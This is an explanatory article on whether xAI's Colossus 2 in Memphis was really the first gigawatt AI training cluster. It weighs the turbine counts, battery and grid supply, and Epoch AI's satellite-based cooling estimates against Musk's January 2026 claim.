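# Was Colossus 2 the first gigawatt AI training cluster? The January 2026 claim and its rivals

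## Musk's claim and the ways to measure a data center's power

Colossus 2 is an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, began work on it in March 2025 to train its chatbot, Grok. On 17 January 2026, Musk wrote on the social network X, "The Colossus 2 supercomputer for @Grok is now operational." He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and added, "Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." He did not specify in the post what the gigawatt measured.

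Some accounts date the post to Monday 19 January, following a Tom's Hardware article that also circulates as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). But that article reproduces the post with the stamp January 17, and the Ukrainian outlet Komersant reported the launch on the afternoon of 18 January in *Musk's company is the first in the world*. The 19th is the date of a reply from the research group Epoch AI, which argued that the site lacked the cooling for a gigawatt and would probably reach that level in May. The Tom's Hardware writer seems to have confused the two dates.

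Most of the early coverage reported the gigawatt as fact. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* cited Musk's post for the figure and added that the machine "already exceeds the peak demand of San Francisco." Komersant applied the San Francisco comparison to the 1.5 GW planned for April. Outlets also described the gigawatt differently. Komersant wrote in its headline of a "1 GW threshold for AI computing", while Tom's Hardware, which doubted the claim, described a facility advertised as one that "consumes" a gigawatt. Computing capacity and electricity consumption are different measures, and Musk had mentioned neither.

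### The two Colossus sites and the earlier gigawatt claims

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. xAI's first large site, Colossus 1, occupies a former appliance factory in Memphis that the company converted into a working data center in 122 days in 2024. In a July 2025 post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Musk said Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He added that the "first batch of 550k" newer Nvidia chips would start going online at Colossus 2 within weeks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 340 MW for the older site's computing equipment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in May 2026 to use the entire site.

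Colossus 2 is larger and more spread out. On 7 March 2025 xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two adjacent plots totaling 100 acres. Its gas turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, owns the chips and now shares their use with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor.

Musk said in May 2025, long before the January 2026 claim, that Colossus 2 would be the first gigawatt training supercluster, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Touts xAI's Colossus 2 As First Gigawatt AI Supercluster*. The research firm SemiAnalysis went further on 16 September 2025, calling the site the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in a headline.

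The site was far from finished at that point, as the article acknowledges. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers as of 22 August, or roughly 200 MW of cooling, which they estimated was enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They put the turbines at about 460 MW, including units still under construction. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, the turbine supplier, expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, and xAI still had to raise the money for the chips. The gigawatt in the headline was therefore a target, about five times the cooling then on site.

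Some readers probably did. The Decoder, a trade publication, summarized the analysis under the subheading "A gigawatt datacenter built in record time", directly above a paragraph that put the cooling at about 200 MW. On 30 December 2025, less than three weeks before Musk's post, Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) still described Colossus 2 as under construction. It also reported a new figure from Musk, who said a third building would bring computing capacity across all of xAI to almost 2 GW.

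### From the generator to the chip

A watt measures how fast something uses or supplies energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, which Epoch AI estimates is enough to serve around a million US homes. A site running at one gigawatt for a full year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* puts the use of all US data centers in 2023 at about 176 terawatt-hours, so one such site would have added about 5%.

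Power can be measured at several stages between a data center's supply and its chips, and people quote figures from all of them. The first stage is supply capacity, the most power that a site's grid connection and its own generators can deliver. Colossus 2 has relied on turbines. The data firm Cleanview estimated their capacity at about 1.3 GW in mid-May 2026 and found no utility power. Supply capacity is an upper limit, and actual use can be lower because an operator can install generators well before the computers arrive, and one without a grid connection has good reason to keep spares.

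The next measure is facility power, the most that the whole site can use. It covers the computers, the cooling, the lighting and the electricity lost as heat in transformers and power supplies. IT power covers only the computing equipment, which consists of the servers, the network and the storage. Server power also leaves out the switches and management machines that sit between the servers. Inside each server, the GPUs share power with ordinary processors, memory and internal networking.

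All of these are capacities. Equipment capacity is usually given as rated power, which is the power the manufacturer specifies a chip or server will use at full load, whether or not it is switched on. Power drawn is what a meter at the site would read at a given moment. It is zero for a warehouse of unplugged servers, however high their rated power, and it normally stays below capacity even at a busy site. Epoch AI puts average consumption at the data centers it tracks at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with one gigawatt of facility power might therefore average 600 to 800 MW.

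The link between facility power and IT power is a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Ordinary PUE is an average: the energy a facility uses over some period, often a year, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same period. A perfect score would be 1, with every watt going to the computers. For questions of capacity the more useful version is peak PUE, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines as facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Turned around, this gives

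facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence about a particular site. Cooling accounts for much of the difference between sites. Colossus 2 uses air cooling, which tends to need more power than evaporative cooling.

The 1.4 ratio is approximate. Epoch AI averaged the Uptime Institute's survey figure of 1.44, for data centers above 30 MW, with SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.35 for AI data centers. The survey figure is an ordinary PUE, which is an average over time. Epoch AI expects the peak ratio to be slightly higher because cooling takes more power on hot summer days, so the true ratio at some sites may well exceed 1.4.

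A site that can use 1,000 MW in total and has a peak PUE of 1.4 would have about 714 MW of IT power (1,000 divided by 1.4). Its owner could call it a gigawatt data center, a critic could say it has only about 700 MW of computing equipment, and both would be right. Epoch AI also gives two ratios based on Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems. IT power is 1.14 times server power, and server power is 1.53 times the power of the GPUs alone. The table uses these ratios to convert in both directions.

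| Measure | At a site with 1,000 MW of facility power | Facility power needed to reach 1,000 MW on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | 714 MW | 1,400 MW |
| Server power | 627 MW | 1,596 MW |
| GPUs alone | 410 MW | 2,442 MW |

A gigawatt of GPUs thus needs a site nearly two and a half times the size of one with a gigawatt of facility power.

For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power on the same day in March 2026. When Epoch AI introduced its public database of large AI data centers in late 2025, it tracked facility power. A year later, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ordered the sites by IT power. Epoch AI's statements from around the time of Musk's post may therefore refer to a gigawatt of facility power, which a site reaches before it reaches a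 gigawatt of IT power.

The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 714 MW corresponds to a range of about 510 to 1,000 MW. This uncertainty can be as large as the difference between two definitions of a site's size.

Power measures computing capacity only indirectly, because newer chips do more computing per watt. To compare sites with different hardware, Epoch AI converts their chips to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would match their performance. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, the low-precision arithmetic that it believes most large training runs use, and divides the result by the H100's rate, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI's estimates give Colossus 1 about 810 H100-equivalents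 per megawatt of IT power and Colossus 2 about 1,170, so a gigawatt would provide over 40% more computing with the newer chips.

H100-equivalents are as ambiguous as gigawatts when nobody defines them. Teslarati relayed a statement from xAI that the two Colossus sites together represented more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 276,000 for Colossus 1 and, as of mid-January 2026, 278,000 for Colossus 2. The total is 554,000, little more than half of the million xAI cited. A different number format or chips that xAI had bought but not yet installed could account for some of the gap.

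### What the post asserts

Musk's wording contains four claims that can be true or false separately: that Colossus 2 was a gigawatt, that it was a training cluster, that it was operational, and that it was the first.

"Gigawatt" could refer to power at any stage from the turbines to the chips. SpaceX defined "gigawatt-scale" only later, in its share-sale filings. Those filings also use the term "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power, one of the stricter measures in the table. Cooling capacity offers a separate check, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and a site cannot run more equipment for long than it can cool. Epoch AI places a site's total cooling capacity between its IT power and its facility power.

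"Training cluster" is a narrower term than "data center". Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. In the July 2025 post, Musk said that the chips at both Colossus sites were for training and that outside cloud providers handled inference. A cluster also needs a network that lets its chips work on one training run together. A site with a gigawatt of chips does not meet that condition if its owner splits them among several customers or connects them in separate groups. SemiAnalysis made this kind of distinction when it called Colossus 1 the largest "single-coherent cluster" in full operation. It excluded Google because Google trains models across several data centers at once.

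The wording of Musk's post makes it hard to tell what he meant by "operational". He applied the word to the supercomputer in a sentence with no number, then gave the gigawatt figure in the next sentence, which has no verb. On a generous reading, part of Colossus 2 had started work and the project as a whole would be a gigawatt cluster. But the post also promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April, which implies that the site had already reached 1 GW, and most outlets understood it that way. "Operational" could also describe either the data center or its GPUs, and SemiAnalysis cautioned in a note to one of its charts that a data center becomes operational some time before the GPUs inside it do.

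"First" depends on the other three, and on applying the same test to every site. A site with 1,200 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 would have more facility power than a rival with 1,100 MW and a peak PUE of 1.2, but less IT power, at 857 MW to the rival's 917 MW. The order in which two sites pass a gigawatt can also depend on the measure used, and comparing one site's turbine capacity with another's server power can easily make the first site look better than it should. No one outside the industry has a complete list of candidates. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

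## Electricity supply at Colossus 2: gas turbines, batteries and the grid

On 17 January 2026, when Musk made his announcement, Colossus 2 had roughly half a gigawatt of gas turbines, and some of those were not ready to run. Its grid connection could add very little. The site therefore could not have used a gigawatt of electricity that day, however many chips it held. Its generating capacity probably passed a gigawatt between mid-April and mid-May.

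### The temporary turbines in Southaven

xAI turned to gas because the grid could not deliver enough electricity on its timeline, according to Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power station in Southaven, just across the state line from the data center, and planned a permanent plant of 1.2 GW there. A plant of that size needs an air permit before construction starts, so xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it would run portable turbines in the meantime. The regulator agreed on 29 July that these needed no permit, provided that each one stayed on a trailer and left within twelve months. The first three arrived on 1 August.

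The fullest account of what followed is the *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), in which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened in February to sue. It draws on emails from xAI's consultant to the regulator. In September 2025 the consultant listed 18 turbines with a combined output of 400.5 MW. It later lowered the ratings, reducing the total for the same 18 to 354 MW. Nine more turbines followed, and the regulator counted 27 as of 18 December, News From The States reported. The NAACP uses the lower ratings to put the output of all 27 at 495 MW or more, compared with 566 MW under the consultant's earlier ratings.

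Not all of that capacity was usable in January. On 11 December the consultant told the regulator that the first 18 turbines were operational and that the other nine would not run until they had pollution controls. Seven of the nine were SMT-130s, the smallest model in the fleet at 13 MW each. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), their controls were still unfinished on 8 January. The other two were TM2500s, which needed only water-injection equipment and could have added about 50 MW together. Usable turbine capacity on the day of Musk's post was therefore probably between 354 and 404 MW. At the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes, 404 MW would support about 290 MW of IT power, and all 27 turbines would support about 350 MW.

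The NAACP's aerial images show at least 27 turbines at the plant on 3 January. The NAACP wanted to show that the plant was a major polluter, so it had a strong reason to count every turbine it could find. The site could have had a gigawatt of supply only if it had about as much generating capacity outside the images as in them.

### When supply passed a gigawatt

The fleet grew from 33 turbines on 14 April to 57 on 15 May, according to counts by the NAACP's expert witness reported in Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a newsletter article from June 2026. The table combines these with the other counts. Its output figure for 14 April is an estimate, based on 25 to 35 MW for each of the six turbines added by then.

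| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Combined rated output |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | 354–400 MW |
| 3 January 2026 | 27 | 495–566 MW |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | about 650–780 MW |
| 15 May 2026 | 57 | about 1,300 MW (Cleanview) |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,200 MW or more (Ontiveros and colleagues); 1,775 MW (Gaffney) |

Musk had promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April. Halfway through that month the site had about half as much generating capacity.

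The two July capacity figures differ by as much as 575 MW, although both cover the same number of turbines. Mississippi regulators counted 69 units, which Gaffney puts at about 1,775 MW. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, written for SemiAnalysis (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), gives more than 1.2 GW. The lower figure makes sense only as a minimum. For a total of 1.2 GW, the 42 turbines that arrived after February would have to average 17 MW each. But of the 30 that had arrived by mid-May, none was a small SMT-130 and half were TM2500s, which the NAACP rates at 22 to 25 MW. If each of the 42 were rated at 25 MW, the fleet would total about 1,545 MW, so the true figure was probably between 1.5 and 1.8 GW.

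The turbines also feed a second data center, a converted warehouse on the Mississippi side of the road. Measured AI and the NAACP call it Colossus 3, while Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* describes a single Colossus 2 campus spanning the state line. The two buildings are a few hundred feet apart and have the same owner, so they count as one site when compared with rivals. But comparing the full turbine capacity with the chips in the original warehouse alone overstates the power available to those chips.

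### Why rated output exceeds dependable output

All of these totals are nameplate figures, meaning the combined rated output of every turbine. An operator cannot count on that much power, because turbines produce less on hot days, when the air is thinner, and sometimes stop for maintenance or because they fail. Colossus 2 had no grid supply to fall back on when a turbine stopped.

The NAACP found from thermal images dated 31 October 2025 that at least nine of the 18 turbines were running, five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. At the lower ratings, those nine could produce at most 165 MW, less than half the fleet's 354 MW. Some of the idle units may have been spares or under repair, or xAI may not have needed them yet because the data center was still under construction.

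The consultant rated an SMT-130 at 16.5 MW in its September list but at 13 MW in its later one, about a fifth less. Measured AI uses the higher figure. Estimates of the fleet's capacity can therefore differ substantially even when they are based on the same number of turbines, which is another reason to treat them with caution.

### The permanent plant and the July 2027 shortfall

Mississippi published the draft permit for the permanent plant on 16 January 2026, the day before Musk's post. The state's permit board approved it unanimously in March, according to Stribling in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. Desoto County News, citing the regulator's documents, reported that the plant will sit "behind the meter", meaning it will supply the site directly and not through a utility. The permit covers 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1,240.5 MW: 17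 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW.

The 41 turbines can supply a gigawatt of facility power even with a tenth of their capacity out of service, but they cannot supply a gigawatt of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. At that PUE, they would support 886 MW of computing equipment at full output, and about 800 MW with a tenth of the capacity down. To run a gigawatt of IT equipment from this plant alone, SpaceXAI would need a peak PUE of 1.24 or lower, with every turbine running at full output.

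Measured AI reported that none of the 57 temporary turbines counted in May was among the 41 turbines covered by the permit, and that the permanent plant was still under construction in June. The site so far depended on trailer-mounted turbines whose legal position was weakening. The twelve months that Mississippi had allowed for the first of them ran out at the start of August. On 31 July SpaceXAI said it would need a year to remove them all (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*).

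A court could shut down the temporary turbines sooner. The NAACP sued in April, asking for an order to stop them until they have permits. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which relays CNBC's report. The state had used that category to exempt them. The judge did not decide whether the company had broken the law. A shutdown order would leave the site with whatever permanent turbines and grid power it had by then.

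In *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026), Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel of SemiAnalysis estimate that Colossus 2 will be short more than 300 MW once the mobile turbines retire by July 2027, as the company has scheduled. The size of the gap depends on how fast SpaceXAI removes turbines and adds computers. With every turbine running, the permanent plant alone would fall 300 MW short of a load of about 1,540 MW. That load is plausible because Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Colossus 2 to add about 2 GW of data center capacity in just under a year. They see a similar shortage across all of SpaceX's sites, with more than 9 GW of data centers on the way and a little over 8 GW of power to run them. They also note that the company often finds power for a site after construction has begun, so it could still close a gap that is eight months away.

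### What the batteries add

Colossus 2 also has a very large set of Tesla Megapacks, which are lithium-ion batteries in containers, designed for power grids. xAI posted about Megapacks arriving at the site in November 2025, as Tesla North reported in *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025). By January 2026 the company had installed about $400 million worth and was adding more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk quietly ramps xAI's power backbone with new Tesla Megapacks*. SpaceX describes the Megapacks across its Memphis-area sites as the "first gigawatt-scale Megapack battery installation".

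Canary Media reported in *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* that a July 2026 satellite image showed 720 Megapacks. Measured AI lists each unit at about 2 MW, with 3.9 megawatt-hours of storage. If all 720 are of that type, they could deliver 1,440 MW, more than the whole permanent gas plant, but they hold only about 2,800 megawatt-hours, so at full power they would run out in just under two hours.

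The batteries would then need recharging, and at a site without a grid supply that energy has to come from the same turbines. If the turbines produce 500 MW and the computers and cooling need 1,000 MW, the batteries could cover the missing 500 MW for about five and a half hours. After that, the site would have to cut its use below 500 MW to leave some turbine output for charging. Over a week or a month, average use cannot exceed what the turbines generate, and it will be slightly lower because batteries lose some energy each time they charge and discharge.

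A bigger battery lets a site draw more power than its turbines and grid connection supply for longer, but it doesn't raise the average power available. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, which could soon be the largest battery installation in the world. On its own, that capacity would run a one-gigawatt site for less than six hours.

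Training makes a site's power use jump by tens of megawatts within a second, which is too fast for turbines to follow. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* describes Megapack batteries as xAI's solution. The batteries can also carry the load for a few minutes when a turbine fails, while a spare one starts. This lets an operator run its turbines closer to full output and use more of their nameplate capacity, but the batteries cannot raise supply above that capacity for long.

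### The grid connection

The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) generates electricity and transmits it across a region that includes Memphis. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, buys electricity from TVA and distributes it locally.

Much of the grid power that news reports link to "Colossus" supplies Colossus 1, the older site about eight miles away. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee* describes a 150 MW substation and 150 MW of Megapacks, both at Colossus 1. TVA's board approved the grid supply in November 2024 and up to 150 MW more in February 2026, also for Colossus 1.

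Colossus 2 had almost no grid power. By May 2025, MLGW had discussed supplying up to 1.1 GW to the site, but it never received a final request. It supplied about 0.5 MW of general service there, according to Measured AI, and stated that it was "not supplying power to their supercomputer, Colossus 2." The 0.5 MW is about 0.1% of the turbine capacity then on site, so including the grid does not change the supply estimate for January.

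In August 2026 SpaceXAI asked TVA to supply the campus directly, as Hardiman reported. The board approved the request on 20 August. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), citing the Memphis Commercial Appeal, gives the size of the request only as more than 100 MW and adds that SpaceXAI will build the transmission lines and transformers itself. TVA's rules require a board vote for any supply of firm power above 100 MW, so the figure may mean only that the request was large enough to need one.

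Musk gave a much larger number in a post on X on 29 November. He wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts, and that the link "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News covered the post that afternoon and took its megawatt figure from Musk. It had found no statement from TVA about the link and no date for when it would first deliver power.

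The voltage is consistent with a connection of that size. Utilities use 500 kilovolts for bulk transmission, and in June Measured AI had already described a substation on the Memphis side with equipment for 230 to 500 kilovolts. The future tense in "will provide" matters more for the dispute over who was first, because a line that SpaceX was still connecting at the end of November added nothing to the site's supply in the preceding months.

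If the link delivers what Musk promised by July 2027, it would more than cover a 300 MW shortfall, provided the SemiAnalysis estimate did not already include it. Together, the link and the permanent gas plant would give the site about 2.2 GW. But TVA may attach conditions. For Colossus 1, it required SpaceXAI to cut its demand by 50% to 80% when the grid is under stress, perhaps four or five times a year for two to four hours each time. If TVA sets similar terms for Colossus 2, the 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries could replace a full gigawatt of grid power throughout each cut.

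### Supply as a ceiling

Measured AI puts the computing equipment in the two buildings at about 700 MW, out of a total of about 1 GW for all the Memphis-area sites on 31 March 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.4, those 700 MW would need 980 MW of supply. The NAACP's satellite images show at least 27 turbines on both 3 March and 7 April, with a combined rating of 495 to 566 MW. Unless the images missed several hundred megawatts of generators, the site could not have run all its chips at full load at the end of March.

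From mid-May onward, the upper limit on the site's power supply was above a gigawatt, so the turbine counts no longer rule out Musk's figure. They do not confirm it either, because the same 69 turbines could have been there whether the data halls were full or half-empty.

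## Cooling capacity seen from satellites

The number of turbines limits how much electricity Colossus 2 could use. Cooling equipment is a closer guide to how much computing the site could run, because operators rarely install chillers long before the servers that need them. By Epoch AI's estimate, the site had about 350 MW of cooling when Musk announced a gigawatt in January 2026. A site with a gigawatt of facility power needs at least twice that much cooling.

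### The rebuttal of 19 January

Two days after Musk's post, Epoch AI wrote on X that Colossus 2 was running but "likely won't reach 1 GW of power until May". It said the site had too little cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200) at full power, "even in winter conditions". A Tom's Hardware article carried by 3DTested put the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW.

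Musk's January post didn't give a number of chips, and the figure of 550,000 comes from the July 2025 post. A later SpaceX filing, quoted by Epoch AI, said that 110,000 of these chips accounted for about 210 MW. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1,050 MW, three times the cooling capacity on site. Musk may have been describing the machine that xAI intended to build.

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt in February 2026, a month after Amazon's New Carlisle site. Its January analysis moved the Colossus 2 date three months later. Epoch AI bases its gigawatt milestone on total facility power, so Colossus 2 fell short even on the easier measure.

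The change led to some confused reporting. On 18 January Komersant cited Epoch AI's analysts as saying that xAI was the first company to exceed a gigawatt for AI training. Epoch AI contradicted this a day later, so Komersant had probably mistaken a forecast for a measurement.

Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have answered the rebuttal publicly. The only response in the Tom's Hardware article came from Grok, xAI's own chatbot, which agreed that the launch might be phased. Its reply is weak evidence, since a chatbot has no inside information about what its developer has installed.

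### How Epoch AI turns fans into megawatts

At the largest AI sites, the equipment that cools the computers usually extends outside the building, onto the roof or the surrounding ground, where satellites can photograph it.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with a refrigeration system inside and many small fans on top. Cooling towers have much larger fans and cool water partly by evaporating it. Dry coolers also have large fans, but they blow outside air over pipes of warm coolant without evaporating water. Backup generators are arranged in similar rows and can look like chillers, but they have no visible fans. Colossus 2 uses chillers and dry coolers.

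The next step is to count the units and the fans on each, and to measure the fans' width and each unit's footprint. This works best with images where each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI buys such images from satellite companies, and sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify equipment or check whether a site is running.

To convert the measurements into megawatts, Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts a unit's capacity from its visible features. It uses separate formulas for chillers and cooling towers. The predicted capacity then goes into this equation:

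IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead is a ratio greater than 1 because the cooling system has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers.

In September 2025 Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough to cool about 200 MW, or roughly 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis had counted almost the same number about two weeks earlier. By mid-January 2026 xAI had added more chillers and nearly finished a first array of dry coolers.

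The same equation applies to the January estimate of 350 MW of cooling. The cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so at a peak PUE of 1.4, that much cooling would support 250 to 350 MW of IT power and 350 to 490 MW of facility power.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's model came closest to a known capacity at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A permit lists the flow through one building's cooling towers as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts three gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove about 211.7 MW. Using only an image of seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, the model estimated 210.5 MW, an error of less than 1%.

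The match at Omaha is weaker evidence about Colossus 2 than its precision suggests, because it tests the formula for cooling towers, and Colossus 2 has chillers and dry coolers. Omaha is also one of only two cases in which Epoch AI has obtained a true cooling capacity.

For other sites, Epoch AI compares the model with indirect figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's results fall between 77% and 118% of those figures. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same data, so the model is probably less accurate at new sites than this range suggests. In its work on construction speeds, Epoch AI gives a wider margin, a factor of 1.5.

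Colossus 1 shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Epoch AI's estimates for it ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on the Epoch AI database. The published capacity was 300 MW. The site has both cooling towers and chillers, which makes it harder to assess than a site with only one type of cooling equipment.

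Much of the uncertainty comes from fan speed, which a still image cannot show. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large when it has identified the equipment correctly.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can make the estimate far too high or too low. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans actually belonged to air-cooled condensers, a form of dry cooling. A misidentification at Colossus 2 would support Musk's claim only if Epoch AI had mistaken evaporative towers for less powerful dry equipment and so underestimated the site's capacity.

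Epoch AI checks its cooling-based estimates against other evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it compared six estimates of facility power per building, based on substations, turbines, chips, cooling and direct reports of capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. This matters less for the January dispute, because Epoch AI could estimate an upper limit on the site's cooling, and argue that it was too low for a gigawatt of chips, without knowing how many chips were inside.

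### Whether an error could rescue the claim

At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with a gigawatt of facility power has about 714 MW of IT equipment and needs at least that much cooling. The table shows what happens if the 350 MW cooling estimate was too low by various amounts. It assumes that the cooling system has to remove only the computers' heat, which favors Musk's claim.

| Assumed error in the 350 MW estimate | True cooling capacity | Most facility power it could support |
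|---|---|---|
| None | 350 MW | 490 MW |
| Estimate was 77% of the true value | 455 MW | 636 MW |
| Too low by a factor of 1.4 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| Too low by a factor of 1.5 | 525 MW | 735 MW |
| Too low by a factor of 2 | 700 MW | 980 MW |

Even if the true cooling capacity were double the estimate, the site would be 20 MW short of a gigawatt of facility power. A peak PUE of 1.43 would close that gap. The true cooling capacity would have to be nearly three times the estimate to support a gigawatt of IT power.

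An error of a factor of two is also improbable. If Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of them within its reported factor of 1.4, the chance that the true capacity was 714 MW or more is about 0.3%. The real chance may be somewhat higher, since mistakes like the one in Wisconsin do not follow such a curve.

A more serious objection is that the same coolers can remove more heat in cold weather. A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the difference in temperature between its coolant and the outside air. If the coolant is at 45°C, the difference is 10 degrees on a 35°C summer day and 40 degrees on a 5°C winter day. The same fans could in principle remove several times as much heat in winter, up to the limit of the pumps and pipes. Cooling also takes less electricity in cold weather, which leaves more for the computers. Operators commonly size their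 computing for summer and leave the extra winter capacity unused, but a company in a hurry could install more chips to use it and slow them down when the weather warmed up.

Epoch AI said that its conclusion held in winter, though its post gave no separate winter capacity. The state of the site supports that conclusion. Most of the cooling in January came from chillers, whose compressors limit how much heat they can move even on a cold day. The first array of dry coolers, which would have gained most from the cold, was still unfinished in the image of 13 January, four days before Musk's post. The turbines then ready to run could produce only about 354 to 404 MW, so even if cooling had needed no electricity, the computers could not have used more than about 400 MW for long.

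xAI could also have brought in mobile chillers. To reach 714 MW of cooling it would have needed another 364 MW, or about 220 units the size of the existing chillers. That is nearly twice as many as the whole site had in September, and they would have had to stand outdoors in view of the satellites. Mobile equipment can still make a useful difference at the margin. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1,390 MW of fixed cooling by February 2027, and counts on mobile coolers to bring it up to about 1,530 MW of IT power.

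Colossus 2 could also have cooling equipment that satellites can't see, but this is less likely. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that such systems typically need cooling towers to release the heat. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no visible fans yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Colossus 2 is built differently, and xAI visibly added outdoor cooling throughout the winter.

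Counting the older site, Colossus 1, does not bring the total to a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 at 239 MW in January. Together that is 579 MW, or about 810 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Even if all 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 had served computers, total facility power would have been about 970 MW. The two sites are also about eight miles (13 km) apart, and Epoch AI normally groups buildings into one data center only if they are within 10 km of each other.

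### The growth of Colossus 2 from October 2025

Epoch AI has since published a timeline of the site. The table combines this timeline with the late-November figure from the main page of Epoch AI's database, and converts each IT power estimate to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Date | IT power | Facility power | Cooling and construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW | Cooling consistent with the first batch of chips |
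| 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | 335 MW | More chillers; first dry-cooler array almost complete, two more under way |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW | First array working; second about half built; another begun at Building 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power; Building 3's roof half finished |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | Building 3 reportedly added |

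On this account, Colossus 2 had about a quarter of a gigawatt of computing equipment when Musk made the announcement, no more than in October. Cooling capacity had grown since October because xAI was preparing for the next batch of chips, which Epoch AI counts from April.

The IT power figures up to June rely on SpaceX's filing as well as satellite images. The filing gives the power of each batch of chips, which Epoch AI interprets as server power. The running totals are 210, 430 and 830 MW, and multiplying them by Epoch AI's standard ratio of 1.14 gives IT power of 239, 490 and 946 MW. Epoch AI used the images to judge when each batch was in place and whether the site could support it. Epoch AI considers estimates based on chips more trustworthy than those based on cooling, but any overstatement by SpaceX would carry over into these figures.

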